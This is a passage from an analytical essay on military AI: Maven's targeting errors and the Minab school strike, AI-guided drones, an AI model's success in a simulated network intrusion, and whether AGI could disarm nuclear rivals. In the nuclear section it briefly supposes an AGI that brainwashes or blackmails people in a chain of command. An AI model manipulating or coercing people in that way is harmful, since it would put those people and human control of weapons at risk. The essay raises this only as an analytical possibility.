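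Nearly nine months later the war was still going on. Iran continued to attack US forces in the region, and O'Connor describes the Strait of Hormuz as effectively blockaded. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thinks the systems are good at producing possible targets but don't show whether striking them will achieve anything. A defender of Maven can fairly answer that no targeting software could have made up for unclear war aims, but that also implies that slow targeting was not what kept the United States from winning.

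### How often is the machine wrong?

According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse and quickly got the developers to improve it. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between overlooking a tank, which wastes an opportunity, and labelling a farm truck as a tank, which may get the driver killed.

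Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 attack in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's vision software spotted a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and two friends, all farm labourers, had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

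Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US special forces received Maven in December 2017. He found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians, which rose after it arrived. This is weak evidence against Maven, because the rise may have had other causes and the number of US strikes that Maven assisted is secret. But supporters who claim that AI has already made air strikes safer ought to be able to produce figures, so the lack of evidence counts more strongly against that claim.

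The US military may not have those figures. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the technology officer had described. If the military doesn't record which strikes used AI, it can't compare their error rates with those of other strikes.

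Faster targeting can also harm more civilians even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of proposed targets are civilian sites and nobody catches the mistakes. A force that strikes 1,300 targets in a month hits 13 civilian sites. If AI lets it strike 13,000, it hits 130. To keep the number at 13, it would have to cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent.

### The school at Minab

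On the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts are higher. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so what follows relies mainly on officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite imagery analysed by Amnesty International shows that a wall had separated the two since some point between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). A US analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military, according to The New Indian Express' *How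 an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. After diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had a few days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Intelligence officers, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed this target and trusted the database record.

The officials also told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied on Maven to catch out-of-date intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

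Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources also blame people, saying the naval compound was the kind of fixed target that staff choose long in advance and check again in the last day or two. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with staff waiting for the software to warn them, unless different people or different software were involved.

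No published account describes Maven choosing the school on its own. The order for an overwhelming opening assault set a pace that Maven made possible. Human review was supposed to be the safeguard, but reviewers who share a false belief and have little time will each approve the same mistake.

Armies want to go faster still. Probasco says army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target, and Airwars reports that a US admiral has since said Maven can already do this. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, with no target checked twice, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In Gaza, Israel's Lavender system at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets. An Israeli intelligence source who used it said he would spend 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

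The same technology could prevent some of these mistakes. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and Zee News reports that it has found some anomalies. The Decoder cites targeting experts who would like targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might flag a school for human review. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

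A country can also lose support abroad over such errors. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Iran has cited American use of AI in its case against the war at the Security Council.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

AI has a clearer benefit in Ukraine, where it solves a problem with steering small attack drones. The pilot steers by video sent over a radio link, which is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops towards the ground and nears the jammers that protect the target. Many drones used to miss because the pilot lost the picture a few hundred metres out.

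With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the radio link still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the same shape in each new camera frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture, and steers to bring it back. This tracking uses neither radio nor satellite navigation, so there is no signal to jam. It can fail if smoke hides the target or if the program locks on to something similar nearby.

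Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for CSIS that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need nearly seven ordinary drones for one hit, but only one or two with AI guidance. The guidance would pay for itself if it made a drone less than five times as expensive. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial, and the gain must be smaller where there is little jamming.

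Air Force Times reports a much less favourable figure from Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, who said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He also has a commercial interest, but he was playing down the technology here. The two figures are compatible if he meant drones that have to find a target themselves. Following a tank that a person has already picked out is far easier than finding one under a net, and most of the proven benefit comes from following targets people have picked.

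AI also accounts for only a small part of what drones have done in this war. Ukraine built more than a million of them in 2024, and people flew the great majority by hand. Both armies also counter jamming without AI, for example by changing radio frequencies or controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables. Russia has put similar AI guidance on some of its own drones. An army would be worse off with only the guidance software than with only the drone factories.

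The United States is nevertheless planning for autonomous weapons. According to a summary on RealClearDefense, Pete Hegseth has announced a new combatant command for autonomous warfare. Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that run US military operations. The announcement is evidence of what the Pentagon expects from such weapons, but it provides little evidence of how well they work.

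### Breaking into networks

Independent testing is easier in cyber operations than on a battlefield. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three out of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

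With only ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that an AI system can carry out a long attack on a poorly guarded network, but not that it could get into a military command system whose operators are watching for intruders.

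The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, is using the AI model Mythos to look for flaws in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. The NSA also wants to know whether the model could hack highly protected foreign systems. A senior official who had recently left the government said that stopping the work completely would be similar to "unilateral disarmament".

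The phrase is weak evidence, because the official was anonymous and the NSA has published no results. The agency's behaviour is better evidence. Although the Pentagon had ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software, the NSA obtained permission to keep experimenting with Mythos, which suggests that officials saw some use in it.

The argument for such tools is strongest in defence. If an adversary's model can find a flaw in a country's power grid, the country needs to find it first, and it may not have enough human experts to search everything. Chinese hackers got into American communications and infrastructure before the latest models existed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, expects AI to make such attacks faster and larger. US experts cited in the same report estimate that China's most advanced models are about six months or less behind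 America's, so an American lead over Chinese attackers may not last long.

### How far does this support the adoption claim?

The evidence supports a moderate version of the case for militarising AI. A country with a hostile neighbour would be wise to fit its drones with onboard guidance for heavy jamming if it can afford to, and to search its own networks for vulnerabilities with the tools its enemies will soon have. The case for targeting software is good where an army has more data than its analysts can handle, but weaker for a small force that runs out of missiles before it runs out of targets. An army that needs five times as many drones per hit could lose lives and territory as a result, even if the difference did not decide the war.

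But the evidence does not support adopting everything as fast as possible. Minab illustrates the risk in Hegseth's rule that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. The software there may have worked as its makers intended, but people used it to work faster than they could check, and so missed the mistake. A slower army would have struck fewer targets on the first day, and it is hard to find anything in the following nine months that depended on striking them all at once.

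According to Newsmax, Palantir's Alexander Karp has said that a system cutting the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Iran is a fair test of this claim because it had no nuclear weapons and faced two much stronger air forces with the most advanced targeting software in use. It was still fighting in November. If that advantage did not defeat Iran, it is no reason to expect a similar one to defeat China or Russia, which could respond with nuclear weapons.

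Advocates of the race claim can reasonably reply that Maven is the wrong comparison, because it speeds up one job, while AGI might do many jobs at once and invent weapons no one has thought of. The war with Iran cannot refute that reply. But advocates who make it can no longer cite drones and targeting software as early proof that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the rest. They have to show that AGI would remove limits that faster targeting left in place, including the supply of missiles and the threat of nuclear retaliation.

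## Would AGI give one state a decisive military advantage?

AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only under two conditions, which Katzke and Futerman set out. The gain in military capability must be too sudden for rivals to match or stop, and it must remove their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. A state that met only the first condition would have a far stronger army, but it might still lose its cities to a nuclear strike if it tried to conquer a nuclear power. If a state's ability to disarm its rivals grew slowly, they would have years to hide more weapons.

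Katzke and Futerman only assume these conditions for the sake of argument, but Aschenbrenner argues for them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner relies on forecasts for the nuclear condition. He expects sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

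James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks the nuclear condition is extremely hard to meet. He uses "AGI" for everything from present models to superintelligence, so he means his argument to cover ASI too. North Korea, his example, has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Wealth and better weapons help less in the auction, because a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. To escape the auction, a state would need either a first strike that left its rival unable to retaliate or a defence that stopped practically everything.

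### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen, and the ocean is noisier than a modern submarine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. AI might help by combining signals too faint to use alone, such as distant sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and the slight surface wake that satellite radar can sometimes see. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. An attacker planning a disarming strike would have to track every submarine at sea at once, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

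A state whose submarines are being tracked has cheap countermeasures. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or jam or sabotage the enemy's sensors. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. But states don't always respond promptly. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and Moscow was slow to adapt. Even then, the navy never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible.

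Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make a much larger search for submarines affordable. One swarm of satellites would use radar to look for wakes, and another would use lasers that can detect a submarine 200 metres down in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would only glimpse submarines, so underwater drones would have to track them continuously. Winter-Levy doubts that they could, because most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Better AI would help drones steer themselves, but someone would still have to build, launch and recharge enormous numbers of them, some in waters the enemy patrols.

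Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable. Maven's vision models already search satellite images, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for a model to learn from. Even an approximate location would help, because in unclassified studies the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, and a smaller area requires fewer warheads. Crews have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, which would not hide them from radar satellites. They could still put netting over roads, drive faster between hiding places, or send out decoy trucks. In a crisis, their government could shoot at the satellites.

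Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, because the problem is computationally intractable. Winter-Levy doesn't go that far. The case against a disarming strike doesn't depend on Geist's claim, since the defender only has to keep the attacker unsure whether every apparent decoy is a decoy.

### A near-perfect missile defence

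A missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, in under 30 minutes. AI could plausibly improve the tracking and sorting, and might help design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but would not stop Russia's. Aschenbrenner points to the Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. At that rate three missiles get through, which Israel could endure because they carried conventional explosives.

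Decoys cost less than interceptors, and hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. Nuclear weapons also do not have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices when so many drugs get across borders. A defence that uses AGI would therefore have to cover every port and coast as well as the sky.

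However, refuting each route separately can make deterrence look safer than it is, because an attacker could combine them. As an invented example, suppose a rival has 300 missiles. The attacker destroys some of them before launch and intercepts some of the rest, and each missile's fate is independent of the others'.

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted in flight | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
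|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 30 | practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

A strike that is 90 per cent effective has almost no chance of succeeding alone, and still a very poor chance when combined with a defence that is 90 per cent effective. If both were really 99 per cent effective, the attack would succeed nearly every time, but the attacker could not know that they were. One type of decoy that fooled the software could also fool it everywhere at once.

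Strategists also disagree about how much retaliation a state could accept. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves nothing useful, since the remainder could still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured limiting the damage, on the view that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. A government that took this view could think it had a decisive advantage well before it reached the bottom row of the table.

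### Could AI make the attack cheap enough?

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make stopping a nuclear missile cheaper than building one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always afford to add more than the other side can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defence would have the advantage. The state that led in AI could then strike first and use its interceptors against any missiles that survived. A rival that built more silos or submarines in response would spend more on each than the leader spent on defeating it.

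Pimpale's forecast doesn't quite support this. Going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, without counting any decoys the rival might buy. Even the tenfold cut is ambitious. Pimpale looks at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by about 70 to 80 per cent.

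Some of that may be possible. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Makers sell too few to spread the cost of design and testing. Pimpale also expects larger savings on military equipment, where paperwork and security clearances add to the cost. A state that AGI had made far richer could also afford to pay more than its rival in every exchange. These possibilities make it less certain that high costs will always protect the weaker side, though they do not establish that a disarming strike will become affordable.

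### Attacking the command system

An attacker might stop the order to fire the missiles instead of destroying them. It could use AI to find mobile command posts, or to break into the networks that detect an attack and carry the president's decision. Claude Mythos Preview's success against an undefended test network is an early sign of the ability needed to break into such networks. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), autonomous weapons could also strike command centres especially quickly.

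The American command system has more than 150 parts, some of them duplicates, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground that would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon recommends isolating the most important computers more rigorously from outside networks and checking orders against random codes printed on paper. A successful attack on a command system would probably only delay retaliation, because the missiles would still exist once the crews had restored communications. Some crews would not need to receive an order. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, known as "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

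The attacker also can't rehearse. If it tests its malware on the real network, the other side may think a war has started, and a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Fearon sees the same difficulty in every kind of disarming strike, because thousands of steps would have to go right the first time. The one exception he admits is AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command. He has no countermeasure for that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

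### Planning and speed against a prepared defence

Below the nuclear level, an AGI that planned better and acted faster than any general might still win wars outright. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, gives reasons to doubt this. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which limits how much intelligence can help. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, even the most intelligent enemy will guess right only half the time, because there is no plan to discover until the coin lands. Some famous victories were also gambles. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 could have ended with its own army surrounded if the French and British had understood sooner where the main attack was coming. Even an AGI that found the best gamble available could not have removed the risk.

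Weisiger makes a similar point about modern defences. Troops who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly inflict heavy losses on attackers, and an AGI that found the route with the fewest losses would still have to take them. Speed would help more, for example by letting swarms of drones overwhelm a local position. But the enemy would respond with jammers and nets, as both armies have in Ukraine, and would aim its heaviest fire at whatever was hurting it most. The side with AGI would lose equipment constantly and could advance only as fast as its factories replaced it.

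Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example replies directly to this, because the Iraqis had ample time to dig in and still lost the ground war in 100 hours. A defence well prepared for this decade's weapons may be useless against weapons from thirty years later. Weisiger accepts that advanced armies crush unprepared ones and that AGI would widen the gap between them. They therefore disagree about whether the second country to reach AGI, be it China or the United States, would be in Iraq's position or Ukraine's. A great power a year behind in software but with modern missiles and its own AI would be much closer to Ukraine's position.

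### From an idea to a fielded weapon

AI has already greatly sped up some research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI program AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at or with the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, expect similar gains on military problems whose answers are easy to check. A team of mathematicians might spend a year and a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars. They expect the same kind of gain in finding new ways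 to identify undersea vehicles.

That is a serious answer to part of Fearon's case, but not all of it. A navy can test a new detector against its own submarines, but it can't test an attack on all of Russia's or learn from its own boats which decoys the Russians have prepared.

The steps that follow the idea are slower. Engineers have to build prototypes and test them, often outdoors and in real time. Officials have to choose a design, find the money and sign contracts. Factories need tools, materials and trained workers. Soldiers then have to practise with the weapon, and generals have to work out how to use it. Fearon thinks many of these delays come from disagreement between people and organisations, which a better design does not settle. Suppose a new system takes ten years of research and eight years of everything else. If AI cuts the research to one year, the system arrives after nine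 years instead of 18, so making research ten times faster only doubles the speed of the whole process. If AI also halves the time for the other steps, the total falls to five years.

Those who expect a rapid transformation reply that AI will speed up the other steps too. Aschenbrenner thinks robots will take over factory work and build more robots. That could happen, but the first generation of robot factories would have to go through the same steps at roughly today's speed.

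The delays hamper the defender too. The United States began building the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade, though a truck-mounted decoy takes much less time. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could find weaknesses in a deterrent faster than its owner can repair them. They think it safer to prepare many different ways of delivering a nuclear weapon, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, but warn that this could start a destabilising arms race.

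Improving software takes the fewest of these steps. If an AI system suddenly got much better at interpreting images and signals that the United States already collects, there would be no new satellites or factories to see, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not know anything had changed. This is probably the quickest way to gain a real advantage over nuclear forces, and the one that gives a rival the least warning. It still depends on the sensors having picked up the submarine.

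### Does the first inventor win?

Katzke and Futerman draw on an article by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe about electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that eventually become useful in almost every field. Such a technology increases military power gradually, as factories, railways, hospitals and barracks adopt it, and the state that spreads it most widely gains more than the one that had it first. If AGI follows this pattern, rivals can keep up, and the date of the first AGI will matter less than the number of engineers who can apply it. That would strengthen the adoption claim and weaken the race claim.

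One weakness of the analogy is that an AGI, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption by redesigning the factory, writing the manuals and training the staff, and a company could run a great many copies of it at once. A RAND report on whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance describes two views. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, and only the speed of that erosion is uncertain. In the second, AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that let the leader stay ahead permanently. Even then, economic dominance can fall far short of military dominance, as Fearon's North Korean example shows.

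*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. It divides the contest into phases, from one in which neither state has AGI to one in which both do. The contest therefore continues after the first state reaches AGI, unlike a race with a finishing line. The important phase for the race claim is the one in which only one state has AGI. If that phase lasts six months, the leader will hardly have time to launch a few satellites, but in ten years it could build much of what Pimpale describes.

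### Stealing the weights

Theft could cut that phase short. Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their research methods, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He feared the theft of weights even more, because a state that stole an automated AI researcher could use it to start its own intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite other writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

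A state that stole a copy of the model would still be behind the owner, which would go on improving its own version. If the thief had fewer chips, it could also run fewer copies. If progress were very fast, a copy three months old might be badly out of date. But the thief may not need to catch up to preserve its deterrent. It may only need to use the model to find weaknesses in its own command networks and invent better decoys. The owner also could not be sure that nobody had stolen a copy, which would add to its doubts about launching a disarming strike.

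The case for racing to build AGI depends on keeping the model secure from the start. If a government spent heavily on AGI but guarded the weights poorly, a rival could steal the model without paying to develop it.

### When would the premise be true?

AGI that works at about the human level and improves over several years probably would not give one state a decisive military advantage. Rivals would have time to copy or steal it and to hide their missiles better, while the leader would still be waiting for its satellites. Such an AGI could give a large advantage over a country without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China already have large advantages over most such countries.

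The premise becomes plausible if AGI turns into ASI within months and several other conditions hold. The new capability must work mainly through software and existing sensors, or through factories that expand faster than any industry ever has. Rivals must fail to notice, steal the weights or disperse their forces in time, and at least one of the cheap countermeasures must fail for reasons nobody has yet identified. A very fast intelligence explosion would make most of these other conditions more likely. Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, agrees that such an explosion could change the answer and thinks governments should prepare for it even if they consider it improbable.

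Listing countermeasures cannot rule out the possibility that ASI could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how human beings might defeat them. Fearon has a good reply. If ASI might do anything that physics allows, nobody can protect against it or has reason to trust their own government with it, so the argument supports stopping everyone's projects more than it supports winning the race. An advocate of racing has to assume that ASI could defeat every submarine captain in the world yet still be limited enough for its owner to control.

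To use its advantage, the leading state would also have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, or credibly threaten to, relying on a new and untested system to have found every target. The United States had the atomic bomb for some years before the Soviet Union did, but did not use that monopoly to disarm it. A government that feared ASI in a rival's hands could hardly count on the same restraint, but it could be confident that the rival would also doubt whether the strike would work.

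## Are rivals racing to military AGI?

China is arming itself with AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing to AGI. Russia also wants AI-enabled weapons, but lacks the chips and companies to compete for AGI. The premise that rivals will build military AI whatever we do is therefore well supported for weapons but poorly supported for AGI. It could still be true of AGI, because governments hide their plans and sometimes change them.

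### What Beijing pays for

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government, and that AGI is not their goal. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 added targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected the first AGI to decide everything would have little reason to set such targets. The latest five-year plan also prioritises robots and other machines that bring AI into the physical world.

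The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains how using AI in factories could give China a lasting advantage even without the best chips. The factories produce data about real work, developers use the data to train better models, and the factories then use those models. Open-weight models need less computing power to run, so more factories can take part. American controls on the chips used for training might not stop this. But *Two Loops* describes a contest to use AI most widely, which a country would not win by reaching AGI first.

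Chan compares China's crash programme in chipmaking to the Manhattan Project. The programme aims to build nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home.

### What the army writes and buys

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages. It first acquired modern machinery, then connected its forces through networks and data ("informatised" warfare), and now wants AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions ("intelligentised" warfare). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this to a doctrine called system destruction warfare. The PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting its sensors, communications and command posts, using AI to help find the weak points.

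The three researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 public notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work. In one notice, the PLA sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it sought software to detect American ships and submarines, predict unrest from news and social media, or generate deepfakes. The PLA also wants machines to advise its commanders, partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement.

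Most of the contracts were small, many were due within three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. This suggests the army is trying many things to see what works. The notices do not show which products worked or entered service, and they leave out classified purchases. The count of 9,000 also depends on a broad definition of AI-related work that includes data collection and virtual reality. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the researchers have since extended the work to three years of notices and find the breadth and pace of the testing remarkable.

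China's leaders expect AI to play a central role in future wars, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). But Chinese defence experts, writing in the country's own journals, see technical obstacles to using it well. The PLA has also lost more than 100 senior officers to purges, many of them over corruption in procurement, so the people responsible for buying new systems may be afraid to approve purchases.

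All this supports the adoption claim, and the US Navy would be wise to assume that China is using software to look for its ships. This evidence is much weaker support for a race to AGI, since tracking ships doesn't require AGI. However, some of the notices are for models from DeepSeek, a private company that wants to build AGI. If a Chinese company built AGI, the PLA would already have a way to buy it.

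### Does China want AGI?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

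Their point about secrecy is stronger than the one about talk, because a government can easily keep quiet. China's leading companies publish the weights of many of their best models. A government that thought these companies were close to a decisive weapon would be foolish to let them give it away. This is evidence only about the present, though, and Beijing could order the companies to stop at any time.

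Some evidence, however, suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which Chan thinks is what Beijing wants. Chinese companies are more explicit. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of achieving AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described ASI as the ultimate goal.

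State policy and capital also support China's open-weight models, according to a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which has an annex on the AI developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. This support is probably the best argument that China is in the race, because a government does not need its own AGI project if it subsidises companies that have one. But the report also says the purpose of releasing the models is to make the rest of the world depend on them. That may be bad for the United States, but it is a plan to win customers, and releasing models openly would be an unlikely way to seek a military monopoly.

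China's spending on chips and computing infrastructure does not by itself show that it is pursuing AGI, because it would need the same chips and data centres to automate its factories. Some writers still infer that goal from the spending. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race*, for example, describes the work as part of a "pursuit of AGI supremacy".

### Where the story of a race came from

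Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the rhetoric of the race, goes further than Rendall and colleagues. They quote him as saying that the story of China racing to ASI for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They think some of those responsible believe what they say and others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

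Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. One of the officials behind the policy, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT, important members of the administration became increasingly worried about AGI. So at least some of the people who shaped the policy were worried about the technology itself and had no AI product to sell.

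An article in The Wire China argues that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why such stories last. Hype about a product ends when the product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at an unspecified date is nearly impossible to check, so it can keep attracting money and political attention. The theory explains how people could believe in a race without evidence, but it cannot show that the belief is false, because companies would have the same reason to publicise a Chinese AGI programme if one existed.

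### How far behind is China?

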